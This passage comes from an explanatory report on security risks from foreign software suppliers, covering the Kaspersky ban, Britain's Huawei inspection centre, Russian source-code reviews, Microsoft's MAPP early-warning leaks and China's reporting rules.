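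An independent reviewer could check every detection rule before release, and Kaspersky offered to let an outside party verify its products. But a virus can spread in hours, and customers would have no protection against it during the review. If the reviewer lets urgent rules through and checks them afterwards, a malicious rule has time to work. The company could instead publish a record of every rule and have customers' machines refuse any rule missing from it. This would make it harder to target one customer secretly, but someone would still have to recognise the malicious rule among thousands of ordinary ones. The company could also still withhold a rule.

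People outside Russia would have to control the updates and be able to write and test rules without help from Moscow, and the customer would then in effect be relying on a different security company.

### The cost of removing it

In 2017, more than 60 percent of Kaspersky's $633 million in annual sales came from the United States and Western Europe, according to the Anchorage Daily News. The company closed its American business after the 2024 ban.

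Customers had to find a replacement before updates stopped, because an antivirus program without updates soon misses new malware. Kaspersky arranged to move about a million American customers to UltraAV, a product of the American company Pango. In September 2024 many Windows users found that Kaspersky's program had removed itself and installed UltraAV without asking them. Kaspersky had emailed customers about the change, but many had not understood that it would happen automatically, and some worried that they had a virus.

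The transfer was meant to keep these computers protected, and nobody has shown that it harmed them. But it also demonstrated the power the Bureau had warned about. Kaspersky used its update system to replace one program that had deep access to customers' machines with another, from a company many customers had never heard of.

The ban may also have left Americans less protected. Kaspersky had argued that its presence in Russia helped it investigate hackers there. It had also exposed spying programs that researchers linked to American and British intelligence, and Western security companies may be less eager to expose such programs. Americans could still buy Kaspersky's threat reports, which preserved some of this benefit without giving the company access to their computers.

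Germany and Australia took less drastic measures. In March 2022, less than three weeks after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, advised users to replace Kaspersky's antivirus software. It warned that Russia could force Kaspersky to attack its customers, or could use the company's systems to attack them without its knowledge. Courts in Cologne and Münster refused to block the warning, but German companies remained free to ignore it. In February 2025 Australia's Department of Home Affairs ordered government bodies to remove Kaspersky products by 1 April. The order allowed exceptions for purposes such as law enforcement, and did not ban private customers from using the software.

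### When a ban without proof makes sense

The argument in Tatel's ruling can be written as a simple inequality. Let p be the chance that someone misuses the product against its buyer in a given year, L the loss if that happens, and C the yearly cost of using something else. C includes the work of switching, spread over several years, and any loss of protection. Banning the product is worthwhile if

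p × L > C.

In an example with invented numbers, a ministry has 10,000 computers. Replacing the software costs $50 per computer per year, or $500,000 in total, and a successful spying operation would cost the ministry $100 million. The ministry should switch if it believes the yearly chance of such an operation is above 0.5 percent. At 1 percent, the expected loss is $1 million a year, twice the cost of switching. At 0.2 percent, the expected loss is only $200,000, so the ministry should keep the software.

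Nobody can measure p this precisely. Two sensible officials could estimate it at 0.2 and 1 percent from the same evidence and reach opposite decisions. When L is very large, even a tiny p justifies a ban, so the argument is strongest for computers that hold military or diplomatic secrets. L is much smaller for a family's computer, so the stronger reason for extending the American ban to private customers is that an attacker could use many of their machines at once, or reach a power company through its antivirus software.

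The inequality also leaves out the risk of the replacement. If the chance that someone misuses the new product is q, the test becomes (p − q) × L > C. In the example, with p at 1 percent, switching to a product with a 0.6 percent risk would save an expected $400,000 a year but cost $500,000, so the ministry would do better to stay with the original supplier.

Safeguards can be a better choice than a ban even if they are not "completely effective". Suppose an outside review of updates costs $100,000 a year and cuts the chance of misuse from 1 percent to 0.3 percent. The review and the expected loss from the remaining risk total $400,000, which is less than the $500,000 cost of switching, even if the replacement carries no risk. The Bureau may have had good reasons to think Kaspersky's proposals would achieve much less than this, but some remaining risk is not a sufficient reason to reject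 them.

A Chinese ministry that uses American security software can do the same calculation with the supplier's country changed, and with the same numbers it will also decide to switch. It too has evidence that p is high. According to the Anchorage Daily News, the NSA barred its analysts from using Kaspersky's software largely because the agency had itself exploited antivirus programs to spy on foreigners. China later ordered companies to stop using some American and Israeli security products.

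Both sides can make this argument, and both may be right about the risk. But a government that wants to help its own software companies can easily abuse it by choosing a high value for p and keeping its reasons secret. From the ban alone, outsiders could not tell whether the government was honestly afraid of spying. They could learn more from how it treats suppliers in friendly countries whose products have the same access and whose governments have similar legal powers.

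## Huawei and the British centre that inspected its equipment

Britain let Huawei supply equipment for its telephone and internet networks on condition that British experts could inspect it. From 2010 a team of engineers in Banbury, Oxfordshire, read the company's source code and tested its products. The arrangement is the longest public test so far of whether inspection can replace trust in a supplier. The team's published findings describe hundreds of ordinary mistakes and mention no backdoor. In July 2020 the government nevertheless decided that phone companies must remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, because American chip sanctions were about to change the products the engineers had learned to inspect.

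### An inspection centre that Huawei owned

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in November 2010 under an agreement between the company and the government. Huawei owned and paid for it. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee examined the arrangement in 2013 and noted that Huawei employed all the centre's staff, according to Information Age's *MPs unconvinced by Huawei's cyber security unit, "the Cell"*. The committee wanted the staff to work for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Failing that, it asked for stronger oversight and more government involvement in choosing staff, according to the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013).

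The government left the centre's staff on Huawei's payroll but gave GCHQ the lead in appointing the senior managers. In early 2014 it also set up an Oversight Board. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that protects computer networks, later chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair. Other members came from government departments, the phone companies BT and Vodafone, and the evaluation centre. The board tried to reach consensus, but GCHQ could overrule the others. The board reported every year to the prime minister's National Security Adviser and published the reports.

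The centre had 38 employees at the end of 2018. They needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers, and newcomers worked under escort until they had it. Three recruits failed the vetting in 2017, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018). The inspectors could request source code and hardware from Huawei's headquarters, and the cyber agency decided which products they examined.

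Every year the accounting firm Ernst & Young, paid by the British government, checked whether Huawei's headquarters could interfere with the centre's budget, hiring or reports. It found no major problems, but its minor findings show that the centre still depended on Huawei. The managing director's authority came from a letter that the company had to renew. At the end of 2020 the letter expired before Huawei issued a new one, and six of that year's nine hardware deliveries came late, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021). The board was satisfied that the late deliveries had not hampered the inspections.

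Although Huawei paid the engineers who inspected its products, their findings were harsh. The board, including Huawei's representatives, agreed unanimously to the reports of 2019, 2020 and 2021.

### Inspectors with part of the code

For years, the inspectors did not have all the source code. They discovered this in 2011, when they tried to build a Huawei product themselves and could not reproduce the version that British networks used. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) explains that staff at Huawei's headquarters had been sending them only the code for features that British phone companies had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it during 2017, and every new package contained more code than the one it replaced.

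The HCSEC Oversight Board had meanwhile assured the government in its *2016 Annual Report* (2016) that the risks from Huawei had been "sufficiently mitigated", although its inspectors had not read all the code that went into the products. Nobody has shown that the missing code hid anything, and sending only the features a customer had bought could have been an innocent decision.

### Matching the program to the source code

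Even complete source code is useful to inspectors only if the equipment runs that code. Inspectors check for this match, called binary equivalence, by compiling the source themselves and comparing the result with the program the company ships.

Suppose the inspectors have the source code of a small login program. They compile it on 12 April 2018 and compare the result with Huawei's file, compiled on 5 March. The files are the same length but differ in four bytes. Three are digits in the build date, which is 20180412 in one file and 20180305 in the other. The fourth is in the instruction after the password check. In the inspectors' file, that instruction opens the system only if the passwords match, but in Huawei's file it opens the system in every case. On ordinary PC processors, changing one byte can turn the first instruction into the second. Huawei's version would accept any password,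 and reading the source code would not have revealed this.

The files therefore do not have to be identical, but the inspectors must be able to explain every difference. This is easy when only four bytes differ. If the compiler arranges its output differently each time, thousands of bytes may change for harmless reasons, and a dangerous change is hard to find among them.

Huawei's products had this problem on a large scale. The company's build machines still contained files from earlier jobs, and some of its outdated compilers did not produce the same output twice. By early 2018 Huawei and the centre had got one of four trial products, a piece of broadband equipment, to build repeatably. No British phone company could install that version, because it depended on other software versions that their networks lacked. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) concluded that nobody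 could be confident that the code the centre had examined was the code running in British networks.

The centre had verified eight product builds by the end of 2019, and Huawei promised equivalence for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020, nine years after the first attempt. The cyber agency doubted the improvement would last, because Huawei was treating the work as a special project for Britain instead of changing how it built its products everywhere.

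A match would also not show that the code is well written or safe. Huawei had promised to supply the build tools along with the code, so a compiler altered in the way Ken Thompson described could put the same backdoor into both files, and they would still match.

### What was wrong with the products

The inspectors' most detailed published analysis compared two versions of the software in Huawei's 4G base station, the equipment that connects mobile phones to the network. They examined how each version used OpenSSL, a free library of encryption code that many companies build into their products. A well-maintained product contains one current copy, so that its maker has to fix a newly discovered flaw only once. The older version contained 70 full copies of four different OpenSSL releases and 304 partial copies of fourteen releases. Huawei had cut the full copies to six in the newer version,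 but that version still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

The inspectors also counted uses of functions that copy data in memory. Huawei's own rules required safe versions of these functions, which check the length of the data before copying it. On a circuit board that handled traffic from outside the network, the inspectors found more than 5,000 direct uses of one family of safe copying functions and more than 600 of the unsafe equivalents, which skip that check. About 22 percent of the uses of text-copying functions were unsafe.

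Some programmers had only appeared to follow the rules. They defined a function with "safe" in its name that discarded the size limit and called the unsafe function. A colleague or inspector reading the main code would see what looked like a safe function, but the finished program would run the unsafe one. The Oversight Board thought that some developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice".

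Another problem was an old operating system that Huawei had bought from an outside supplier. All the programs on it shared one area of memory, so an attacker who broke into any of them could take over the rest. The supplier's normal support was due to end in 2020, but Huawei had put the system into products it had promised to support for longer. Replacing it sometimes meant sending engineers to change circuit boards all over the country.

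The board's figures show how much of this the centre could check, and how slowly the repairs went:

| Year | Product evaluations completed | Binary equivalence | Boards with the old operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | One product built repeatably | Problem identified |
| 2018 | 39 | No further products validated | No credible repair plan |
| 2019 | 42 | Eight builds | 17% updated or replaced |
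| 2020 | 24 | Eight builds | 52% updated or replaced, 23% past their supported life |

The pandemic partly explains why there were fewer evaluations in 2020, but the work was hard to keep up with even in a normal year. In 2019 four British phone companies were using five different versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the inspectors had to examine each one.

Huawei accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its software. The board was sceptical, because similar promises since 2012 had brought no discernible improvement. Its doubts seemed justified in 2019, when the inspectors found critical flaws in broadband equipment that could be reached from ordinary users' connections. Huawei patched the flaws on time, but the patch included a command that switched off other protections. By the end of 2020 Huawei had fixed most of the individual problems on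 the board's list, yet the cyber agency still saw "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's engineering.

In its 2018, 2019 and 2020 reports, the board said it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks. It could give even that only because the centre had studied the equipment closely enough to know its weaknesses. The board stressed that it was not saying British networks had become less safe. Phone companies had designed them so that outsiders could not easily reach the vulnerable equipment, and in 2020 the cyber agency knew of no case of anyone exploiting the flaws in Britain.

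These findings show that Huawei's software fell well short of good practice, but not that it was worse than its competitors'. Britain never published a comparable inspection of Ericsson or Nokia, the European companies that would replace Huawei.

### Carelessness or sabotage

The cyber agency said in 2019 and again in 2020 that it did not believe the defects were "a result of Chinese state interference". It described them as basic engineering failures that many different attackers could exploit.

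Both sides used the 2019 report to support their case. Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, claimed that it confirmed there were no backdoors in the company's equipment, according to a Huawei statement (2019). The law firm Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) described it as strengthening American officials' concerns.

Guo's claim went further than the evidence. The agency's opinion covered only the defects that inspectors had found, and the same report explained that the inspectors could not be sure they had read the code the equipment was running. Most of the defects were probably accidental. They were scattered through the products, and several were published flaws that any criminal could look up, whereas an intelligence service would want a way in that only it knew about.

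A product full of accidental flaws is a good place to hide a deliberate one. If a base station had 500 exploitable flaws and inspectors found 400, a spy could plant one more with a fair chance that they would miss it or mistake it for an accident. The spy might not even need to, since 100 usable flaws would remain undetected. The American officials who worried about Huawei could therefore be right about the danger even if the company had never done anything dishonest.

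### Why Britain ordered the equipment out

The government still allowed Huawei equipment after the board published its worst findings. In January 2020 it decided to exclude the company from the core of 5G networks, where the most sensitive functions are, and limit it to 35 percent of the rest. Inspection by the centre was one of the conditions for using the equipment.

The United States put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019. Huawei began replacing American components with parts from elsewhere, and the centre's first look at the modified products suggested that it would need more people and skills for examining hardware. In May 2020 the United States also required foreign factories that used American technology to get a licence to make chips to Huawei's designs. Nearly all advanced chip factories use such technology, so Huawei would have to redesign its products around chips from other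 sources.

The cyber agency concluded that it might no longer be able to provide enough assurance about some of these products. The inspectors had needed years to understand specific products, made from specific parts with specific tools, and Huawei's engineering was so inconsistent that they could not assume one product would resemble another. A hurried redesign with unfamiliar chips would force them to start again. On 14 July 2020 the government announced that phone companies would have to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of the year and remove what they had by the end of 2027.

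This technical argument makes sense, but it was probably not the only reason. The American government had been pressing Britain to exclude Huawei, and 38 Conservative members of Parliament had rebelled against their own government over the issue in March. The long deadline suggests ministers did not think the installed equipment was already being used to spy for China, since they would hardly have left it running for seven years. Removing it faster would also have been expensive. The government expected its restrictions on Huawei to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years, even with the 2027 deadline.

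The sanctions also made it hard for the British centre to obtain testing tools, because it belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on the Entity List as well. In November 2020 Huawei and the cyber agency moved the centre into a separate company that was not on the list. The centre's work was still needed because the order covered only 5G, and other parts of the network still used Huawei equipment. In October 2022, under a new telecommunications security law, the government made the 2027 deadline legally binding on 35 network operators.

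### The American route

The United States never tried to set up a similar centre. In October 2012, after an almost year-long investigation, the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from Huawei and its Chinese competitor ZTE "could undermine core US national-security interests", as Mobile World Live reported. The committee recommended keeping both companies out of government systems and urged private phone companies to buy elsewhere. It complained that Huawei had not fully answered its questions, and kept part of its evidence in a classified annex. Its public case rested mainly on what Huawei could do and on China's power to make the company cooperate.

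From August 2019, Section 889 of the US defence act for 2019 barred federal agencies from buying equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three Chinese makers of cameras and radios. A year later it also barred agencies from contracting with companies that used such equipment. This put pressure on thousands of private businesses, even those that never installed a Huawei product on a government site.

Huawei sued in Texas in March 2019 and argued, as Kaspersky had, that Congress had punished a named company without a trial. A federal judge dismissed the case in February 2020. He held that Congress was deciding how to spend public money and protect government networks, and that Huawei remained free to sell to everyone else. As in Kaspersky's case, the judge did not have to decide whether the company had spied.

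Small rural phone companies had bought much of the Huawei equipment in American networks because it was cheap. Congress promised to pay for its removal and set aside $1.9 billion in 2020, but the Federal Communications Commission found that the approved claims would cost about $4.98 billion. Some of the companies said they could not finish the removal without the rest of the money. Congress did not authorise the missing $3.08 billion until December 2024, and in the meantime these companies had to keep running equipment that the government had declared a threat.

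### The NSA inside Huawei's network

In March 2014 The New York Times and the German magazine Der Spiegel revealed that the NSA had broken into Huawei's own network. They relied on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The operation, codenamed Shotgiant, had reached servers at the company's headquarters in Shenzhen. The NSA copied emails, including those of senior executives, and obtained the source code of some products.

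The NSA had a defensive aim, which was to find out whether Huawei worked with the Chinese military. It also wanted to learn how to exploit Huawei's equipment, because many of the people and governments it was spying on used that equipment. This second aim was close to what American officials feared China would do, except that the NSA was using a foreign company's products without the company's consent.

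The published documents did not establish that Huawei was spying for China. The NSA had been reading its executives' email, so the lack of proof counts in the company's favour, but only slightly. The journalists had only some of the NSA's files, and the agency might have kept any proof secret to protect its access. Huawei's executives also might not have known about any arrangement between Chinese intelligence and a few of their engineers.

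China took the operation as proof that the United States attacked technology suppliers as well as warning about them. It also meant that a government that bought from Huawei to avoid American surveillance might have installed equipment whose weaknesses the NSA had studied from the inside. The flaws that the British inspectors later found would have been as useful to American intelligence as to Chinese intelligence. Switching to a supplier from a friendlier country reduces the risk that the supplier will cooperate with a hostile government, but the buyer still needs well-made equipment to keep other spies out.

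### The European Commission's proposal

In January 2020, European Union countries agreed on recommended 5G security measures, including restrictions on high-risk suppliers, but each government could decide how far to go. In June 2023, the European Commission said that Huawei and ZTE posed materially higher risks than other 5G suppliers. By then, only ten of the 27 member countries had used their powers to restrict or exclude such suppliers.

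On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed to make restrictions compulsory through a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act. The Commission would be able to designate countries that raise serious cybersecurity concerns and list high-risk suppliers linked to them. Mobile phone companies would then have 36 months to remove those suppliers' products from key parts of their networks. Deadlines for fixed and satellite networks would follow. The proposal also covers other critical sectors, such as energy and transport, and does not name Huawei or China.

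Huawei objected that the Commission would be judging suppliers by their country of origin instead of by technical evidence. Britain had spent a decade collecting such evidence and still could not determine from it whether the equipment contained a backdoor. Phone companies did learn from the evidence which weaknesses to repair, however, and a rule based on a supplier's nationality does not identify weaknesses in any equipment, European or Chinese.

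The proposal can become law only if the European Parliament and the member governments agree on a text. Without such a law, each country will continue to make its own decision on Huawei.

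## Source-code reviews and early flaw warnings as possible leaks

Anyone who reads a product's source code to look for backdoors is likely to find ordinary flaws too, and could use them against the product's other customers. GCHQ, which oversaw the inspection of Huawei's equipment, also breaks into foreign networks and could use such flaws to do so. American officials feared that Russia wanted to find flaws to exploit when it demanded to read the source code of Western security software. Microsoft runs a similar risk with a programme that tells security companies, some of them Chinese, about flaws before it publishes a fix. Public evidence confirms one leak, from Microsoft's programme in 2012, but more serious suspected leaks remain unproven.

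### Russia's demand to read the code

Foreign companies that want to sell firewalls, antivirus programs or encryption products in Russia may first have to let Russian testers read the source code. Two agencies run these reviews: the FSB, which the US government has accused of hacking American targets, and FSTEC, a defence agency that protects state secrets and counters cyber espionage. Reuters' *More Tech Giants Are Bowing to Russian Demands for Security Secrets* (2017) reports, based on FSTEC's records, that the agency reviewed 13 Western products between 1996 and 2013 and 28 in the three years before the article.

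The increase came after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and its relations with the United States collapsed. Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 had also given Russia good reason to look for American backdoors. The reviews could serve both defence and attack, and it is unclear from their number which purpose mattered more.

Cisco, IBM, SAP, McAfee and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) agreed to Russian reviews of their source code. A company that refused could wait indefinitely for approval to sell in Russia, where spending on information technology was expected to reach $18.4 billion in 2017. American officials warned companies about the danger but could not forbid the reviews unless the technology had restricted military uses or the deal violated sanctions.

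The companies tried to limit the risk by choosing where the testers worked. SAP used a secure site in Germany, and McAfee used its own premises in the United States. Testers read the code in "clean rooms", where they could not copy or change it. Cisco said it sometimes showed regulators small parts of its code, after checking those parts for flaws that hackers could use. This check reduces the risk, but regulators could still see any flaws that Cisco missed.

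Private Russian companies did much of the source-code reviewing. One of them, Echelon, was an FSB-approved testing centre that also did business with the Russian military. In 2016 Symantec decided to stop using outside testers that had ties to a foreign state or earned most of their money from government-required tests. It said one Russian laboratory was not independent enough. Symantec did not believe that Russia had tried to hack its products, and it lost approval to sell some of its business software in Russia because of the decision. None of the American officials who spoke to Reuters could name a hack that a review had made possible.

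### ArcSight, used by the Pentagon and read by Russian testers

ArcSight, then an HPE product, collects activity records from servers, firewalls and individual computers, sometimes hundreds of thousands per second. It searches them for suspicious patterns, such as many failed logins within a few seconds, and alerts an analyst. The US Army, Navy and Air Force used it, and it guarded the network on which the Pentagon exchanges classified information. Reuters' *HP Enterprise Let Russia Scrutinize Cyberdefense System Used by Pentagon* (2017) revealed that Echelon had reviewed ArcSight's source code for FSTEC in 2016 because HPE wanted to sell the product to the Russian state.

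HPE replied that the testers worked under close supervision at its research centre outside Russia, and that no code left the building. Bruce Schneier, an American security expert, wrote in *HP Shared ArcSight Source Code with Russians* that the company had given Russia a copy, which contradicts HPE's account. He also pointed out that any weakness the testers found could be used against every ArcSight customer, not only the Pentagon.

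Testers can remember what they read even if a clean room stops them from taking the code away. Suppose, as an invented example, that ArcSight silently discarded any record longer than 10,000 characters. A tester could easily memorise that flaw. An attacker who learned of it could then add thousands of meaningless characters to each false login, and the analysts would never see the failed attempts.

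Echelon's president, Alexey Markov, said he had to report any flaw to the Russian government, but did so only after telling the maker and getting its permission. FSTEC also said its laboratories told the maker first. If they always do, the reviews make the product safer for everyone, including the Pentagon. But a laboratory could report some flaws and keep others secret, and HPE would have no way to tell, because its supervisors could see which files the testers opened but not what they noticed.

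HPE said the review had found no "backdoor vulnerabilities" but gave no further details, so the testers may still have found ordinary flaws. Echelon's directors wrote in 2014 that the company had found vulnerabilities in half of the Russian and foreign software it reviewed, so flaws in ArcSight would not be surprising.

### From reading a product to attacking its users

Alan Paller, who founded the SANS Institute, a training organisation for security analysts, told Reuters that hackers would have to get past firewalls and other defences before they could exploit a flaw in ArcSight. The flaw would also have to exist in the version the Pentagon was running, and HPE could remove it in any update without knowing that anyone had found it. Hackers also could not learn from the source code which detection rules the Pentagon's own analysts had added.

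ArcSight is more dangerous to expose than most programs, however, because it is meant to detect what else an attacker is doing. An intruder who has already stolen a password gains a great deal by disabling ArcSight. Keeping a flaw secret from HPE would also leave Russia's own users vulnerable, since the state-owned VTB Bank and other Russian organisations used the program. Russia could warn them quietly or give them a rule that blocks the attack, but each person told would make the secret harder to keep.

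The ArcSight review gave Russia a possible advantage, but Reuters found nobody who knew of a hack that resulted from it. As in the Kaspersky case, the lack of a known hack is weak evidence, because an intelligence service might have kept what it learned for later. ArcSight would still have had its flaws if the review had been refused. Hackers often find flaws by studying the finished program, and having the source code only makes the search faster.

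The Pentagon lacked the information it needed to judge the risk. Its network agency said HPE had not told it about the review, and military contracts did not specifically require suppliers to disclose one. The agency had not asked for its own source-code review before buying ArcSight. By 2017 the program was so embedded in military networks that the Pentagon's logistics agency said it could not consider a competitor without overhauling its systems.

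Congress responded in August 2018 with Section 1655 of the same defence act that restricted federal purchases from Huawei. Suppliers must tell the Defense Department whether, since August 2013, they have let a government on its list of cyber threats review the source code of a product that the department uses or plans to use. The section does not forbid such reviews, but the department can attach conditions to a purchase if it sees a danger. This is a sensible response to an unproven risk, because the department can look for the same flaws in code that a rival has read. But the department did not propose contract rules to carry out the law until November 2024.

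### Why Microsoft warns security companies early

Microsoft usually publishes its security fixes, called patches, on the second Tuesday of each month. Attackers compare the old and new versions of a program to find the instructions that changed and work out which flaw the patch repairs. Many organisations take days or weeks to test and install a patch, and remain open to attack until then.

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which began in 2008, is meant to protect users of Microsoft software until they install a security patch. Microsoft sends security companies a technical description of each flaw before it releases the patch, and occasionally includes proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates how an attack works. An antivirus company can use this information to write a detection rule and send it to customers by the day the patch comes out.

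An attacker who obtains the same description learns where the flaw is before anyone can install the repair. A warning that reaches about 100 companies is also hard to keep secret. If each company independently had a 0.1 percent chance of leaking a given month's warning, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 percent. The 0.1 percent figure is invented, but the calculation shows how a large group can be leaky even if nearly all its members are honest.

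Microsoft has publicly confirmed one breach. In March 2012, attack code for a flaw in Windows' remote desktop feature appeared on a Chinese website, a few days after the patch. Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognised in it data he had written for his own report. That May, *MAPP Update* (Wee, 2012) announced that Microsoft had found a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, in breach of its confidentiality agreement and had removed it. The announcement did not accuse the Chinese government of involvement in the leak.

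### The SharePoint attacks of July 2025

Researchers at a hacking contest in May 2025 demonstrated serious flaws in SharePoint, a Microsoft product that organisations use to store and share documents. One let an attacker impersonate a legitimate user, and another let the attacker install malicious code remotely. The flaws affected only servers that organisations ran themselves, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft finds China-linked hackers are targeting SharePoint deployments* (2025).

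Microsoft warned MAPP members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and published a patch on 8 July. Satter reported in *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* that Microsoft first saw attempted attacks on 7 July. The patch did not fully repair the flaws, and hackers soon found ways around it. The security company Eye Security confirmed more than 400 compromised systems, according to Red Hot Cyber (2025).

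Microsoft blamed three groups based in China. *The West's Tepid China Deterrence Is Not Working* (Uren, 2025) described two of them, Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, as state-backed and said they usually steal secrets. The third had been installing ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, and stealing cryptographic keys that could let it back into a server after the owner installed the patch. Beijing denied involvement.

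Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) reported on 25 July, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft was investigating a possible leak from MAPP. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* reported that Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys information about flaws and reports it to the products' makers, thought this the "likeliest scenario".

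The dates give his suspicion some support. Under MAPP's older rules, published by Microsoft, entry-level members received information 24 hours before the patch and a more trusted group received it five days before, which fits the warnings of 7 and 3 July. An entry-level member would have had only hours to turn the information into an attack on 7 July, so a leak from one of the earlier warnings is more plausible.

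But the researchers and the Zero Day Initiative, which ran the contest, had known about the flaws since May at the latest, before any of these companies did. A hacker could have stolen the details from one of them. News of the contest also made it public that SharePoint had a serious flaw, and a skilled team could have searched for it independently. For the much larger attacks later in July, hackers did not need a leak, because they could study the published patch to find what it had missed.

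Uren points out that the same thing happened in 2021, when Chinese hackers began exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email server shortly before the patch. Microsoft investigated whether details had leaked through MAPP. A second coincidence makes a leak more likely, but Microsoft has not published proof in either case. In August 2025 it declined to disclose the status of the SharePoint investigation.

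### China's 48-hour rule

China's rule on reporting flaws gave Microsoft another reason to worry about its Chinese partners. Three government bodies issued the rule on 12 July 2021, and it took effect on 1 September, according to Mok's *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (2021). A company that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The company rarely has a patch ready by then, so the ministry often learns of the flaw while customers are still unprotected.

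According to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, the ministry shares the reports with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, China's computer emergency team. CNCERT/CC runs a database whose partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Another partner is Topsec, a military contractor that the study links to the theft of data from Anthem, an American health insurer. Cary told The Record that it was as if the United States made companies report flaws to its civilian cybersecurity agency and then let the CIA and the NSA work with that agency on the database.

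The study establishes that intelligence officers can get the reports. The evidence that they use them for attacks is weaker:

- Microsoft saw Chinese hackers use more previously unknown flaws in the rule's first year and called the rule a "likely" cause. Cary and Del Rosso cautioned that less than a year of data does not make a trend.
- In 2017, Recorded Future's *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* found signs that the ministry checked serious flaws for their usefulness before letting a separate database publish them. That was four years before the rule.
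- Leaked documents from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, suggest that flaws from a Chinese hacking contest reached a government ministry, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Those flaws came from contestants, not from companies reporting under the rule.

None of this evidence traces a specific flaw from a company's mandatory report to its use in an attack. China's foreign ministry said the rule was meant to prevent leaks, and that it expressly supports reporting flaws directly to makers, including foreign ones.

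The rule can be used defensively, because a government that knows about a flaw can protect its own networks. Foreign companies may not share the benefit. According to Duo's *How Security Flaws Became a National Resource in China*, one foreign company that had been filing reports told researchers that it received none about flaws others had found in its products.

American intelligence also keeps flaws secret. The NSA used one in Windows for years before warning Microsoft, and in May 2017 criminals used the agency's stolen attack code to spread the WannaCry ransomware worldwide. American companies, however, report flaws to the government voluntarily. The European Union made reporting compulsory on 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours, but only for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Such reports are less useful to a government for new attacks, because the flaws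 are no longer secret.

### The limits on Chinese members

It is unclear whether the Chinese rule obliges a MAPP member to pass on a flaw that Microsoft has disclosed to it in confidence. The rule's main duty covers flaws in a company's own products. But in December 2021 Chinese regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business because it had not promptly told them about a flaw in Log4j, a free program that Alibaba had not written. A Chinese security company could reasonably conclude that not reporting a Microsoft flaw to regulators was risky.

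If the rule does apply, the length of Microsoft's notice determines whether a company must report a flaw before the patch is released. A company that learns of the flaw five days before the patch must report it at least three days before the release. With 24 hours' notice, the deadline falls a day after the release, when anyone can study the patch. A company could still report sooner than required, or an employee could secretly pass the information on.

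In July 2025, Microsoft restricted Chinese companies' access to early flaw warnings through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), and it confirmed the change on 20 August. The limits apply in countries where companies must report flaws to their government, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). About a dozen Chinese companies belonged to MAPP. Instead of proof-of-concept code, they would receive only a general written description at the same time as the patch, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here*.

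By April 2026 the published rules were slightly more generous. Microsoft gave companies with a legal duty to report flaws general information six hours before the patch, but no proof-of-concept code. It barred them from the levels that give one or five days' notice. The Chinese reporting duty that triggers these limits remains in force, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*. The membership list Microsoft displayed in June 2026 still included Alibaba, Baidu and several other Chinese companies.

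The new limits depend on a company's legal duties, so Microsoft does not have to prove that any particular member leaked. Some Chinese members have close ties to the state. Qi An Xin, a MAPP member in 2025, also received flaw reports through CNCERT/CC's database and ran a centre for cooperation between the military and private companies. These ties gave it an opportunity to pass on Microsoft's warnings, but they are not evidence that it did. In The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025), Mei Danowski, who studies China's security industry, said that two other long-established Chinese companies were reasonable partners for Microsoft if they were not under sanctions.

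Six hours is little time to write and test a detection rule, so the limits also leave Microsoft's customers in China who rely on Chinese security software less protected. Microsoft could reduce this harm by giving each member a slightly different version of its proof-of-concept code. If attack code later contained one member's version, as the 2012 code contained Auriemma's data, Microsoft would know whose copy had leaked and could restrict only that company. But a careful spy would rewrite the code first, and a member could pass on the idea behind an attack without copying any code.

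## China's order to remove American and Israeli security software

Journalists learned that the Chinese authorities had told an unknown number of the country's companies to replace security software from 16 American and Israeli suppliers with Chinese products by the middle of 2026. The news came five months after Microsoft confirmed that it had restricted the early warnings it gave Chinese security companies. The authorities do not appear to have published the order or any evidence against the suppliers, so outsiders have to infer the motive from the timing and the choice of targets. A preference for Chinese suppliers and a fear of spying both fit much of that evidence. Retaliation over trade fits the January order poorly but may help to explain a formal review that followed in August.

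### What the order required

Reuters first reported the order on 14 January 2026, citing unnamed people who had been briefed on it. They said officials feared the software could collect confidential information and send it abroad (*Beijing tells firms to stop using US, Israeli cybersecurity software, sources say*, reprinted in The Jakarta Post, 2026). Reuters could not establish how many companies had received the order, and two Chinese regulators did not answer its questions.

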